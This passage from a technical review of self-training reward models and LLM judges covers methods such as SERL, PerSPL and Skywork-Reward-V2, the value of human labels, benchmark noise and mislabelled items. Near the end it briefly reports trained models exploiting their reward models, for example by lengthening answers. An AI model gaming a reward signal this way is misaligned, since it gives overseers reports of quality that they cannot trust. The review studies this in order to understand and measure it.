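In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) changed the kind of pair they selected as training went on. Their seed judges, trained on 15% of the labels in a dataset, score each answer separately between 0 and 1. A pair counts as clear if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. The judge trains on clear pairs as long as it finds enough of them (600 on one dataset). Otherwise it trains on pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers look good (0.95 and 0.60, for example) or both look bad. If neither rule finds enough pairs, training stops.

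The team tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on four datasets. The table shows average accuracy across the models.

| Dataset | Seed judge, 15% of labels | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chat) | 57.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Summarize | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| StackOverflow | 67.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |

The judges almost matched those trained on all the labels. Again, the weak starting point partly explains this. On StackOverflow, a much larger dataset, training on 15% of the labels was already nearly enough to match full training, and self-training added only 2.4 points. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, although the paper calls them human, so on that dataset the judge was getting closer to another model's judgments.

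The round-by-round results are better evidence about fresh data. On the first three datasets, the first round added 4.5 points on average, more than any other. The second round used more pairs with a clear difference in quality and added the least, and Llama 2 13B got worse on UltraFeedback. The third round used pairs of similar quality, and accuracy rose again. Huang and colleagues conclude that more of the same easy pairs eventually stop helping and may do harm. After the second round, their pool still contained useful pairs, but the original rule did not select them.

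They also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided the seed judge and its confident labels are both right more than half the time. The length-bias example in the previous section meets both conditions for three rounds, with every majority label kept, yet its judge ends slightly less accurate than the seed. The proof assumes that training on mostly correct labels always helps, which is the question here, and the second-round fall on UltraFeedback contradicts that assumption. For the guarantee to hold, the labels would have to be mostly right within each kind of pair.

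### Recalibrating on labelled examples

A newer method checks the judge's scores against labelled examples before each relabelling. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained judges to predict the preferences of individual users, each of whom had supplied only a few dozen to 150 comparisons. The unlabelled pool contained single answers instead of pairs, and the judge labelled each one as good or bad for a particular user.

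This is harder than comparing two answers to the same request. Suppose a judge gives the better and worse answers to one request 101 and 100, and those to another request 1 and 0. Both comparisons are right, but a single cut-off for good answers would accept the bad answer that scored 100 and reject the good one that scored 1. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add a penalty of

$$\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2$$

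for each labelled pair, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The penalty pulls the middle of each pair towards zero, which makes scores for different requests comparable.

In the first round, the judge trains only on labelled comparisons. A separate calibration curve for each user then converts the judge's scores into the probability that the user would prefer an answer, and the judge labels the answers whose probability is clearly above or below one half. In later rounds, the judge trains on both the labelled comparisons and the self-labels. After every pass through the data, the method refits the curves using only labelled comparisons. Between rounds, it relabels the pool and restarts the trainable part of the judge from random weights.

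Xu and colleagues tested the penalty and the self-labels separately. The table shows average accuracy for users whose comparisons were in the training set, in two of the four settings.

| Training | HelpSteer2, simulated users | Reddit summaries, 150 labels per user |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled comparisons only | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| With the penalty | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| With self-labels | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| With both | 71.6 | 70.9 |

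Self-labels made the judge 2.9 to 6.5 points worse across the four settings without the penalty, and 0.5 to 1.8 points better with it. This is a real example of mistakes with a shared cause, because when the scores for a request are all too high, every answer to it looks good. The problem could not be seen beforehand in the judge's accuracy on pairs, because the penalty made almost no difference until the self-labels were added. For new users, the self-labels added between 0.0 and 0.6 points, and in three of the four settings the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

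The confidence threshold hardly mattered. Accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and labelling every answer lowered it by 0.19 points compared with the standard setting. Huang and colleagues similarly found that the loosest threshold they tried worked best, but He and colleagues warn that training on all the self-labels would leave the judge unchanged. This difference is probably because PerSPL's labels already contain outside information from the calibration curves, so PerSPL depends less on the threshold to make them useful.

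PerSPL is only a partial test of self-labelling. Its judge is a small trainable layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, which had already been trained on a lot of preference data. The paper also doesn't report scores for each round, so it is unclear whether repeated relabelling helped or a single pass would have been enough.

### What fresh pairs might add

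A fresh pool of response pairs could help by covering new topics, by containing answers closer in quality to what current models write, or just by being larger. To separate these effects from those of repeated training, researchers would have to train two copies of a judge on the same number of self-labels, drawing one copy's pairs from new pools and the other's from a reused pool. No published experiment appears to have done this.

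Some teams use a fresh pool of pairs in each round. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) started with a million labelled examples, then ran three rounds, each on a new batch of 500,000 unlabelled ones. The judge labels each pair by majority vote and discards the doubtful cases, and a second model writes a justification for the chosen label. The second model can also justify a wrong label, so if both models share a mistake, the next judge would be trained on that mistake and an argument for it. The final judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 10.1 points higher on RM-Bench than an ordinary scalar reward model. It had both fresh pairs and written justifications, so we can't tell from this comparison how much either contributed.

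Other methods fill the pool differently but also change several other things. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) contrasts He and colleagues' existing pairs with SPA, a method that generates new answers to unseen prompts in every round and labels them itself. The two also use different labelling rules, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much the new answers help. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a reward model for text and images, adds more public datasets each round, but these come with labels, which its trained judge helps to check.

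The best evidence on topics comes from the earlier one-round experiments by Wang and colleagues, although their labels were set by how the pairs were built. Pairs about safety, coding or mathematics raised the seed judge's RewardBench score from 75.4 to between 79.3 and 79.6, about half the gain from pairs built from reasoning requests, which raised it to 83.5. Coding requests even raised the Safety score from 69.2 to 85.3, nearly as much as safety conversations did. The clearest sign that topic matters is the 4.1-point gap between the coding and reasoning pairs, because only those two sets shared a source and a method of construction.

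In the same experiments, training with off-target answers gave a score of 83.8, compared with 80.7 for deliberately bad ones. An off-target answer can be fluent, accurate and well organised, so it is probably harder to spot than a deliberately bad one. This supports using pairs where both answers look good, and answers from a newer model would provide more such pairs.

*Fake it till You Make it* (2025) used this approach for images. Its reward model learned to tell a fixed set of target images from the image generator's latest output, so the worse examples improved every round. The reward model also improved every round, but the gains became marginal after several rounds. J-Zero also draws its pairs from the current answering model. Both methods label each pair according to how it was constructed, so the judge doesn't have to label pairs of similar quality.

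A self-labelling judge has no such help. In PerSPL, Xu and colleagues directly tested the effect of unfamiliar answers by keeping the labelled comparisons fixed and changing only which models had written the unlabelled answers. Six of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had also written the labelled answers, while the other two, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo, had not.

| Share of the pool written by the two unfamiliar models | Gain over labelled data alone (points) |
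|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 |
| 25% | 3.07 |
| 50% | 2.14 |
| 75% | 1.22 |
| 100% | 0.66 |

The gain shrank by four fifths as the pool moved away from the labelled data. Part of the decline may be due to reduced variety, because the last pool had two authors instead of six. Conditions otherwise favoured self-training, because the team had flipped 20% of the training labels at random, and a successor judge can average out such scattered mistakes.

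New kinds of mistakes make human labels outdated, and a judge trained on those labels is most likely to miss these same mistakes. This is a problem for the argument that fresh answers keep a judge up to date, because fresh pairs most need an outside check on their labels where they would otherwise be most useful.

Reusing a pool also lets the judge compare its verdicts on the same pair over time, which fresh pairs don't allow. *ConsistRM* (2026) stores the labels from earlier rounds and combines their average with the current verdict, which reduces the influence of any one unusual verdict. Like other consistency checks, this can't remove a bias that persists across rounds.

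The evidence for adding more pairs is weakest. In Huang and colleagues' study, adding extra clear pairs in the second round improved the judge less than changing how pairs were selected from the same pool in the third. If a judge labels its own data, its developer would probably do better to look for harder pairs in the existing pool and check a sample of their labels than to generate another large batch of easy pairs.

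## Whether human labels raise the ceiling

Human labels can contain information that the seed judge lacks, so in theory they should raise the ceiling on self-training, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, a fixed set of human labels did no better than labels assigned by construction. In a larger project, carefully checked labels on new pairs helped a lot.

### One set of human labels, used four times

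Wang and colleagues repeated their loop with human labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 annotations, in place of labels assigned by construction. They produced the training labels by weighting people's ratings so that verbosity counted against an answer. The rest of the loop stayed the same.

In a third run, they fine-tuned the seed on HelpSteer2, then used that model to judge constructed pairs and continued from there. The table shows RewardBench scores, where the seed scored 75.4.

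| Round | Labels by construction | HelpSteer2 labels | HelpSteer2 first, then constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | – |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | – |
| 5 | 88.3 | – | – |

The run with human labels started higher but levelled off at 87.0, and by the fourth round it was 0.7 points behind. That gap is too small to rank the two sources of labels, since shuffling the answers can change a score by almost as much. But the judges had learned different things. In the fourth round, the one trained on human labels was better by 2.9 points on Reasoning and 1.1 on Safety, but worse by 3.9 on Chat and 3.1 on Chat Hard.

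These runs don't test whether fresh human labels help, because the team reused the same pairs and labels in every round. After the first round, the only new training material was the judge's own written reasoning. The plateau at 87.0 therefore shows how much this judge could improve by training repeatedly on one set of human labels.

Nvidia's scalar reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 from a Llama 3 model of the same size, scored 88.8, so even that set could support a higher score. Wang and colleagues report the labelled runs only on RewardBench, so we don't know whether human labels would have helped more on MT-Bench or HelpSteer2, which test agreement with people directly.

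The judge that started from a model trained on human labels scored 3.1 points higher than the original loop after one round. After two rounds it was only 0.6 points ahead, and its own score had fallen. The team stopped there, so it's unknown whether starting from human labels would have led to a higher final score.

They also trained judges for one round on mixtures of constructed and human-labelled data. Constructed data alone gave 83.5 and human-labelled data alone 85.6, while five mixtures scored between 83.3 and 85.8. Two very different mixtures tied for the best score, one with twice as much human-labelled data as constructed and the other with five times as much constructed data as human-labelled. An equal mixture scored 84.2. The scores show no clear pattern, and the best is only 0.2 points above human labels alone, so this experiment gives little reason to combine the two.

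### Correct answers and majority answers

Lin and colleagues compared their majority-answer labels with labels from another outside source, the answer keys that came with their visual questions. In that version of the loop, they paired an answer that matched the key with one that didn't.

The majority-answer set worked better than the correct-answer set, although some of its answers were wrong. Average scores were 8.6% higher on reasoning and 9.5% higher on visual question answering, in relative terms. This was partly because more pairs survived the filter. When the team cut the majority-answer set to the size of the correct-answer set, its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

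Lin and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap comes from poor reasoning behind correct verdicts. In one of their examples, the judge gives style more weight than accuracy and misses a transcription error. But a judge can also reach a majority label through poor reasoning, so this explains the gap only if the problem is worse with the answer key.

It may well be worse. Suppose the judge works out the right verdict on a share $k$ of pairs and guesses on the rest, separately in each order. A guess passes the swapped-order check a quarter of the time, so the share of surviving judgments with real reasoning behind them is

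$$\frac{k}{k + (1-k)/4} = \frac{4k}{1+3k}.$$

This is 80% when $k = 0.5$ but only 31% when $k = 0.1$. The answer key admits questions that the model usually gets wrong, where $k$ is probably low. The majority rule tends to select questions that are easier for the model, because enough of its answers have to match.

This experiment is also only indirect evidence about human labels, because an answer key doesn't show which of two correct answers a person would find clearer or more useful. It doesn't support majority votes in general either, since known answers clearly beat them in Tan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics.

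### New human labels in every round

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a loop in which people label new pairs as training proceeds. The team, at Skywork AI, collected 40 million existing response pairs from public datasets, many with unreliable labels. They then ran eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. *Train and test.* A scalar reward model trains on pairs labelled by LLMs. The team picks the best version by its accuracy on pairs labelled by people.
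2. *Find weak spots.* The team looks for human-labelled pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. *Label.* Several strong LLMs label the retrieved pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. People label further pairs, and both collections grow.

In this design, human labels mainly guide and test the training, while LLMs produce most of the labels. The eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and the team says this took only "a modest amount of human annotation". An automatic stage then checked the remaining pairs, partly with a second reward model trained only on human-verified data. In all, 26 million pairs were kept.

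To see what people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated parts of the first round. The reward model's average score rose by only 0.1 points when LLMs alone checked the labels of new pairs, but it ended 2.3 points above the starting model when people checked them. Giving the LLMs similar human-labelled examples to follow added 0.9 points, so some of the benefit carried over to pairs that nobody had labelled by hand.

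A second experiment compared ways of collecting the human labels.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, LLM assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, and the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The first gain is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and close to what LLMs achieved without people. The larger gains came when annotators had to look up facts and have an LLM test code by running it. Human labels may improve judges more because people can check things than because of their immediate preferences.

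These ablations cover only the first round, because repeating all eight would have taken too long, so we don't know whether human labels still helped as much by the eighth. But in an early version of the project, training on 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, whereas training on checked pairs kept improving it. The largest gains came in the automatic stage, after people had stopped labelling, which suggests that their labels made large-scale automatic labelling worthwhile.

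The final 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with about 70 for the team's earlier models of the same size and family. This increase can't be attributed to human labels alone, because the new model also had far more data and help from stronger LLMs. The starting model mattered too, since Qwen3-8B trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged only 79.3.

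This is the best evidence that human labels can raise a judge's ceiling, but it dates from mid-2025. Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models for automatic labelling at scale. LLMs have improved a lot since then, so LLM-only checking would probably add more today than the 0.1 points it added in their study.

### Choosing which pairs people label

Since human labels are expensive, it matters which pairs people see. Take the earlier example of 4,000 self-labelled pairs in 80 kinds, where every label in eight of the kinds is wrong because of a shared bias. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and their labels replace the judge's. A kind has 50 pairs, so people must relabel at least 32 of them before most of its labels are right:

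$$0.8 \times 32 = 25.6 > 25.$$

They would need 256 labels if they knew which eight kinds were faulty, but if they picked pairs at random, they would have to relabel about 2,560 pairs, or 64% of the pool, to reach the same point. A small random sample would show that about 10% of the labels were wrong, but wouldn't correct the judge.

Active selection, a common approach, asks people to label the pairs the judge is least sure about. If the judge is well calibrated, its verdicts on those pairs are the most likely to be wrong, so each human label is more likely to correct a mistake. But active selection would miss the eight faulty kinds, because the judge is confident about them.

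The Skywork method can catch such mistakes because it searches from pairs that people have already labelled. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is

$$n = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5, \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A confident mistake, with $p = 0.05$, leads to eight more pairs. A hesitant correct verdict at $p = 0.6$ leads to four, and a confident one at $p = 0.95$ to one. The method still depends on having at least one human label near each kind of mistake, so some of the labelling has to be broad.

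People are also needed to decide whether a suspected bias is really a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favour long answers. It helped on LLMBar, a human-labelled test where length says little about quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries did tend to be better (correlation 0.79), and the correction cut the share of the best summaries the judge found from 52% to 43%. Rules against long answers, like those in SERL, could therefore do harm if nobody checks them against human labels for the task.

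### How far a judge can replace human labels in testing

Developers also need human labels to measure whether a model has improved, and there is a proven limit on how much a judge can reduce the number needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a developer who wants to know how often a model's answers are right. People score a random sample of $n$ answers as right or wrong, and a judge scores a much larger number.

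The judge's average alone can be misleading. If its scores are right 84% of the time, it could overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy by up to 16 points, depending on which way its mistakes fall. The standard remedy is to measure the judge's average error on the human-scored sample and subtract it from the judge's average on the larger set. With the best weighting and unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate is

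$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $s$ is the human score and $\rho$ its correlation with the judge's score. Without the judge, the variance would be $\operatorname{Var}(s)/n$. The judge therefore cuts the number of human labels needed for a given precision to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of what it was. Dorner and colleagues prove that this fraction can't fall below one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

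A small example shows why. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also scores 90 of them correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes, and its own ten mistakes are good answers that it rejects. Half of its 20 rejections are then false alarms. The squared correlation is 4/9, so the developer still needs about 56% of the human labels. More generally, if both are right with probability $b$, where $b$ is more than one half, the fraction in this best case is

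$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{1}{2b},$$

which approaches one half only as $b$ approaches 1.

The result assumes right-or-wrong scores, a random sample of human labels and an estimate that is correct on average. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives graded scores. A judge that is much better than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. The team saw savings beyond a factor of two when leading models judged much weaker ones, but such cases were rare in their tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

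The theorem is about measuring models, so it does not limit how few human labels a developer needs to train a judge. It does apply to a self-training loop if the developer uses the old judge to help test its successor. Suppose the successor is right on about 88% of pairs. Measuring this with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 4,200 human-labelled pairs. An old judge with the same accuracy could reduce this to 2,400 at best, if the two judges never made the same mistake. If they shared half of their mistakes, the developer would still need about 3,400. The overlap could easily be larger, because the successor learned from the old judge.

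Some newer methods change the assumptions to try to get more out of human labels. *Metric Match* (2026) chooses which examples people score instead of drawing them at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in the estimate the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. Both still need some human labels or outside knowledge of the judge's errors.

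### Human labels in "label-free" loops

Developers who call a loop label-free usually mean that no human labels pairs during the rounds. They still use human judgments before and after the rounds. The table shows where three of the main loops use them.

| Loop | Before the rounds | Choosing or testing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Llama and Mixtral models | Human verdicts in MT-Bench and HelpSteer2 |
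| Lin and colleagues | An instruction-tuned Llama vision model | Partly human-labelled benchmarks, also used to decide when to stop |
| Chu and colleagues | A Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the first judge | Benchmark scores, used to choose the final round |

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, commonly uses human preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their seed model has to be "already reasonably aligned" with human preferences, so their results are a poor guide to fields where the seed model has learned little about what people want.

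J-Zero relies the most on earlier human labelling, because its first judge is the reward model produced by the eight Skywork rounds. Skywork had raised the RM-Bench scores of 8-billion-parameter Llama judges from at most 72% to about 93%, and J-Zero's ten rounds then added 1.3 points. An experimental Skywork version, which also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 96.0%. J-Zero had a different aim, so this isn't a direct comparison, but its judge had most of its ability on this test before J-Zero's rounds began.

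The same caution applies to He and colleagues' PairRM judge, and RecurSE uses human-checked examples for validation. A stricter test would use a base model that had never learned from human preferences as the initial judge.

Even a loop that passed that test would need people to evaluate the final judge. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues assume that measuring a judge's performance still requires human oversight, and ask how few annotations would be enough.

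## What a flat benchmark score says about the judge

Developers usually track a judge's progress by its score on a fixed set of labelled pairs. When the score stops rising, the judge may have stopped improving, but there are three other possible causes. The judge may already get every pair right except those with wrong or disputed labels, which can't show further improvement. The improvement may be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Or the judge may be getting better at one kind of pair and worse at another.

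| Cause of the flat score | What else one would expect to see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has stopped improving | Flat scores on harder tests too | Try successive judges on new, harder pairs |
| The test has run out of useful pairs | Strong and weak models with similar scores | Read the pairs the judge still gets "wrong" |
| Sampling error hides the change | Small rises and falls without a trend | Compare the two judges pair by pair |
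| Gains cancel losses | Categories moving in opposite directions | Look at each category separately |

### How small a change RewardBench can detect

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 test pairs. If a judge gets 88% of them right, and the pairs are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{2985}} \approx 0.006,$$

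or about 0.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.84 points if we treat them as independent, so it has to reach roughly 1.7 points to pass the usual 5% test. In the five rounds run by Wang and colleagues, only the first two gains are that large. The last step, from 87.7 to 88.3, is well within the noise. But the judge gained 2.3 points between the second round and the fifth, which is more than sampling error would normally produce, although none of the three steps is convincing on its own.

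A paired comparison is more sensitive because both judges take the same test. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, tell us nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the new judge gets right, and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. If the judges were equally good, a changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, and

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

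would rarely exceed 1.96. If every pair counted equally, a gain of 0.6 points would be 18 more right verdicts. With 39 pairs gained and 21 lost, $z$ is 2.3, which is good evidence of a real difference. With 109 gained and 91 lost, the score rises by the same amount but $z$ is only 1.3. The gain passes the test only if the judges differ on no more than 84 pairs.

The judges in this case probably differed on more pairs than that. The fifth-round judge's score changed by 5.6 points depending on whether the better answer came first or last, so swapping the answers must have changed its verdict on well over 100 pairs. Even a paired test might therefore not have shown whether the last round improved the judge. A positive result would also not show that the round works reliably, since another run with different sampled judgments might produce a better or worse judge.

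### How averaging hides changes

RewardBench gives its four categories equal weight, although Chat has 358 pairs, Chat Hard 456, Safety 740 and Reasoning 1,431. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code also have equal weight, although there are more than twice as many code pairs. One Chat pair is therefore worth 0.070 points and one code pair 0.013. The standard error is still about 0.6 points, but a paired test has to weight each changed verdict by the points its pair is worth.

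With this weighting, the score rose by 0.6 points between the fourth and fifth rounds, although the judge got only about three more pairs right in total. It gained about 18 pairs in Chat Hard and seven in Safety. It lost five in Chat and about 17 in Reasoning, assuming that mathematics and code fell by the same amount. Between the third and fourth rounds, the score rose only from 87.5 to 87.7, because gains of about one point in each of the other categories offset a 1.7-point fall in Reasoning.

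The published starting score was also calculated differently from the trained judges' scores. Lambert and colleagues originally included a fifth group, older preference test sets, at half weight. Their score for the seed Llama model, 75.4, includes this group and matches the one Wang and colleagues report. The trained judges' scores don't include it. On the four categories alone, the seed model scores 76.1, so the first-round gain was about 7.9 points rather than 8.5, and the total gain about 12.3 rather than 12.9.

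### From RewardBench to harder tests

RewardBench was the first public benchmark for reward models, and parts of it were easy from the start. Many pairs in its Chat category match a strong model's answer with a much weaker one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with that of Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter model. Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers that miss the point. Safety tests whether a judge prefers refusals when requests are dangerous but not when they are harmless. Reasoning mostly pairs correct code with buggy code. The best judge in the original paper averaged 90.8 across the four categories, and EvalPlanner had reached 93.8 by 2025.

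Researchers responded with harder tests. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses difficult questions with known answers and pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that style gives less of a clue to which is right. A judge has to choose correctly whichever answer comes first. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing. In *RM-Bench* (2024), even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but J-Zero's judge now gets about 90% of these pairs right.

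*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unpublished questions from real users. The judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model scored 84.1 overall, but only 66.3 on requests with precise constraints, such as answering without the letter "u".

Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but they can be less precise. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six equally weighted categories, some of them small, which gives the top score a standard error of about 1.1 points. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. RM-Bench has nine comparisons for each prompt, nearly 12,000 in all, according to *AdaJudge* (2026). But the nine comparisons for each prompt reuse the same six answers, so the test is less precise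 than it would be with that many independent comparisons.

The best 2026 results are closer to the maximum score on some tests than on others. J-Zero's judge averaged 93.95% on RM-Bench in August. In February, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 judges on RewardBench 2, HelpSteer3 and the PPE set. It split RewardBench 2 into pairs, so guessing scores 50% and the results aren't comparable with the four-answer scores. HelpSteer3 is a newer human-preference dataset in the HelpSteer2 series, and the PPE set consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models.

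| Test | Lowest of 20 judges (%) | Highest (%) | Highest-scoring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 82.7 | 93.4 | GPT-5-chat |
| HelpSteer3 | 72.5 | 79.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking |
| PPE human preferences | 60.4 | 69.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different sets of prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out one category of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 500 prompts for development, so its scores cover only 1,263 prompts.

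### Wrong labels

A perfect judge can't score 100% on a test with wrong labels. If 5% of the labels in a two-answer test are wrong, the perfect judge will score 95%, and another judge can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They used the answers of 114 models and assumed that a model of ability $\theta$ matches an item's label with probability

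$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ sets how sharply the level changes with ability, $c$ is the level for very weak models and $d$ is the level for very strong ones. They fitted each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If $d = 0$ fits better, stronger models agree with the label less often, which suggests the label is wrong.

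The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. A panel of strong models, with GPT-5.4 combining their verdicts, classified 81% of these as mislabelled or open to dispute, compared with 3% of the rest. Because LLMs did the checking, a mistake that most strong models share could make a correct label look wrong.

Most of the faults came from assigning labels by rule. In one RewardBench pair, the label favours an answer that claims women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. RM-Bench often pairs a short correct answer with a detailed one containing a planted mistake, and Land and Bikel argue that the short answer's lack of detail can matter more than the mistake. J-Zero's judge improved mainly on pairs of this kind, so some of its gain may reflect agreement with doubtful labels.

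Errors also pass from older datasets into newer ones, and some questions have no single best answer. When a judge scores high, its remaining mistakes are therefore worth reading, because the benchmark may be at fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark that leading models had almost solved, and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of faulty grading.

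### When people disagree

Even carefully collected human labels limit the score if people have different preferences. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the label is one random person's choice. A judge does best by always picking A, which matches the label 70% of the time. Two random people would agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so a judge at its limit can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

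For a whole test, let $G$ be the share of cases in which two people agree. The highest score a judge can expect then lies between

$$G \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2G - 1}}{2}.$$

In MT-Bench, people agreed with each other about 80% of the time, which puts the limit on how often a judge can agree with them somewhere between 80% and 89%. The limit is at the lower end if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and at the upper end if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Wang and colleagues' judge stayed near 79% through most of its rounds. It may have had almost no room to improve on that test or as much as ten points, so its flat score is weak evidence that it had peaked.

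The limit is probably lower on PPE. The best judge tested in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) matched 68.6% of the users' votes. The best in Lai and colleagues' comparison, which used much stronger models, matched 69.8%. Gemini 3 Pro matched only 62.7%, seven points below its predecessor, so the votes evidently reflect taste as well as quality. Lambert and colleagues report limits of 60 to 70% for several older preference datasets for the same reason.

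Test designers can raise the limit by collecting more votes per pair. With the 70:30 split, the majority of three votes favours the more popular answer 78% of the time. They can also use questions with a definite answer, as JudgeBench does, but then the test no longer measures which of two correct answers people would prefer.

### Does a higher score make a better training reward?

Benchmark accuracy predicts a judge's usefulness fairly well when the judge only has to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

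The connection between benchmark scores and results was much weaker when 17 reward models were used to train another model by reinforcement learning. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the one being trained.

Frick and colleagues used human votes to test whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it trains another model. They used nine leading reward models to label training data for copies of the same Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained models. The reward models' RewardBench ranking correlated negatively with the voters' ranking, and four of the trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model. The experiment covers only nine reward models from 2024, all chosen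 for doing well on RewardBench, and a misleading correlation is more likely in such a narrow range. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did. This would make sense if training pushes a model toward answers that its judge wrongly rewards.

*RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and the quality of the trained models, but more recent work is less encouraging. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some do no harm in training. Weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually gave a better prediction of the trained model's quality, but the prediction could still be weak. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made answers longer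 and longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three tests. They then used each judge in a separate run to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model kept improving with Qwen3-14B as judge and got much worse with RRM-32B.

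The difference may lie in the judges' reasoning. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judges gave the same essential reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on different reasons, such as a preference for bullet points, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Gemini's explanation isn't the only possible good one, but the check can detect improvements and declines in reasoning that accuracy misses. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to give sound reasons, its HelpSteer3 accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 73.1%, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on different reasons fell from 45.8% to 34.6%. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter judge only on whether its verdicts were right, its RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at about 88%, but the share resting on different reasons rose from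 20.1% to 29.0%.

### When a rising score doesn't carry over

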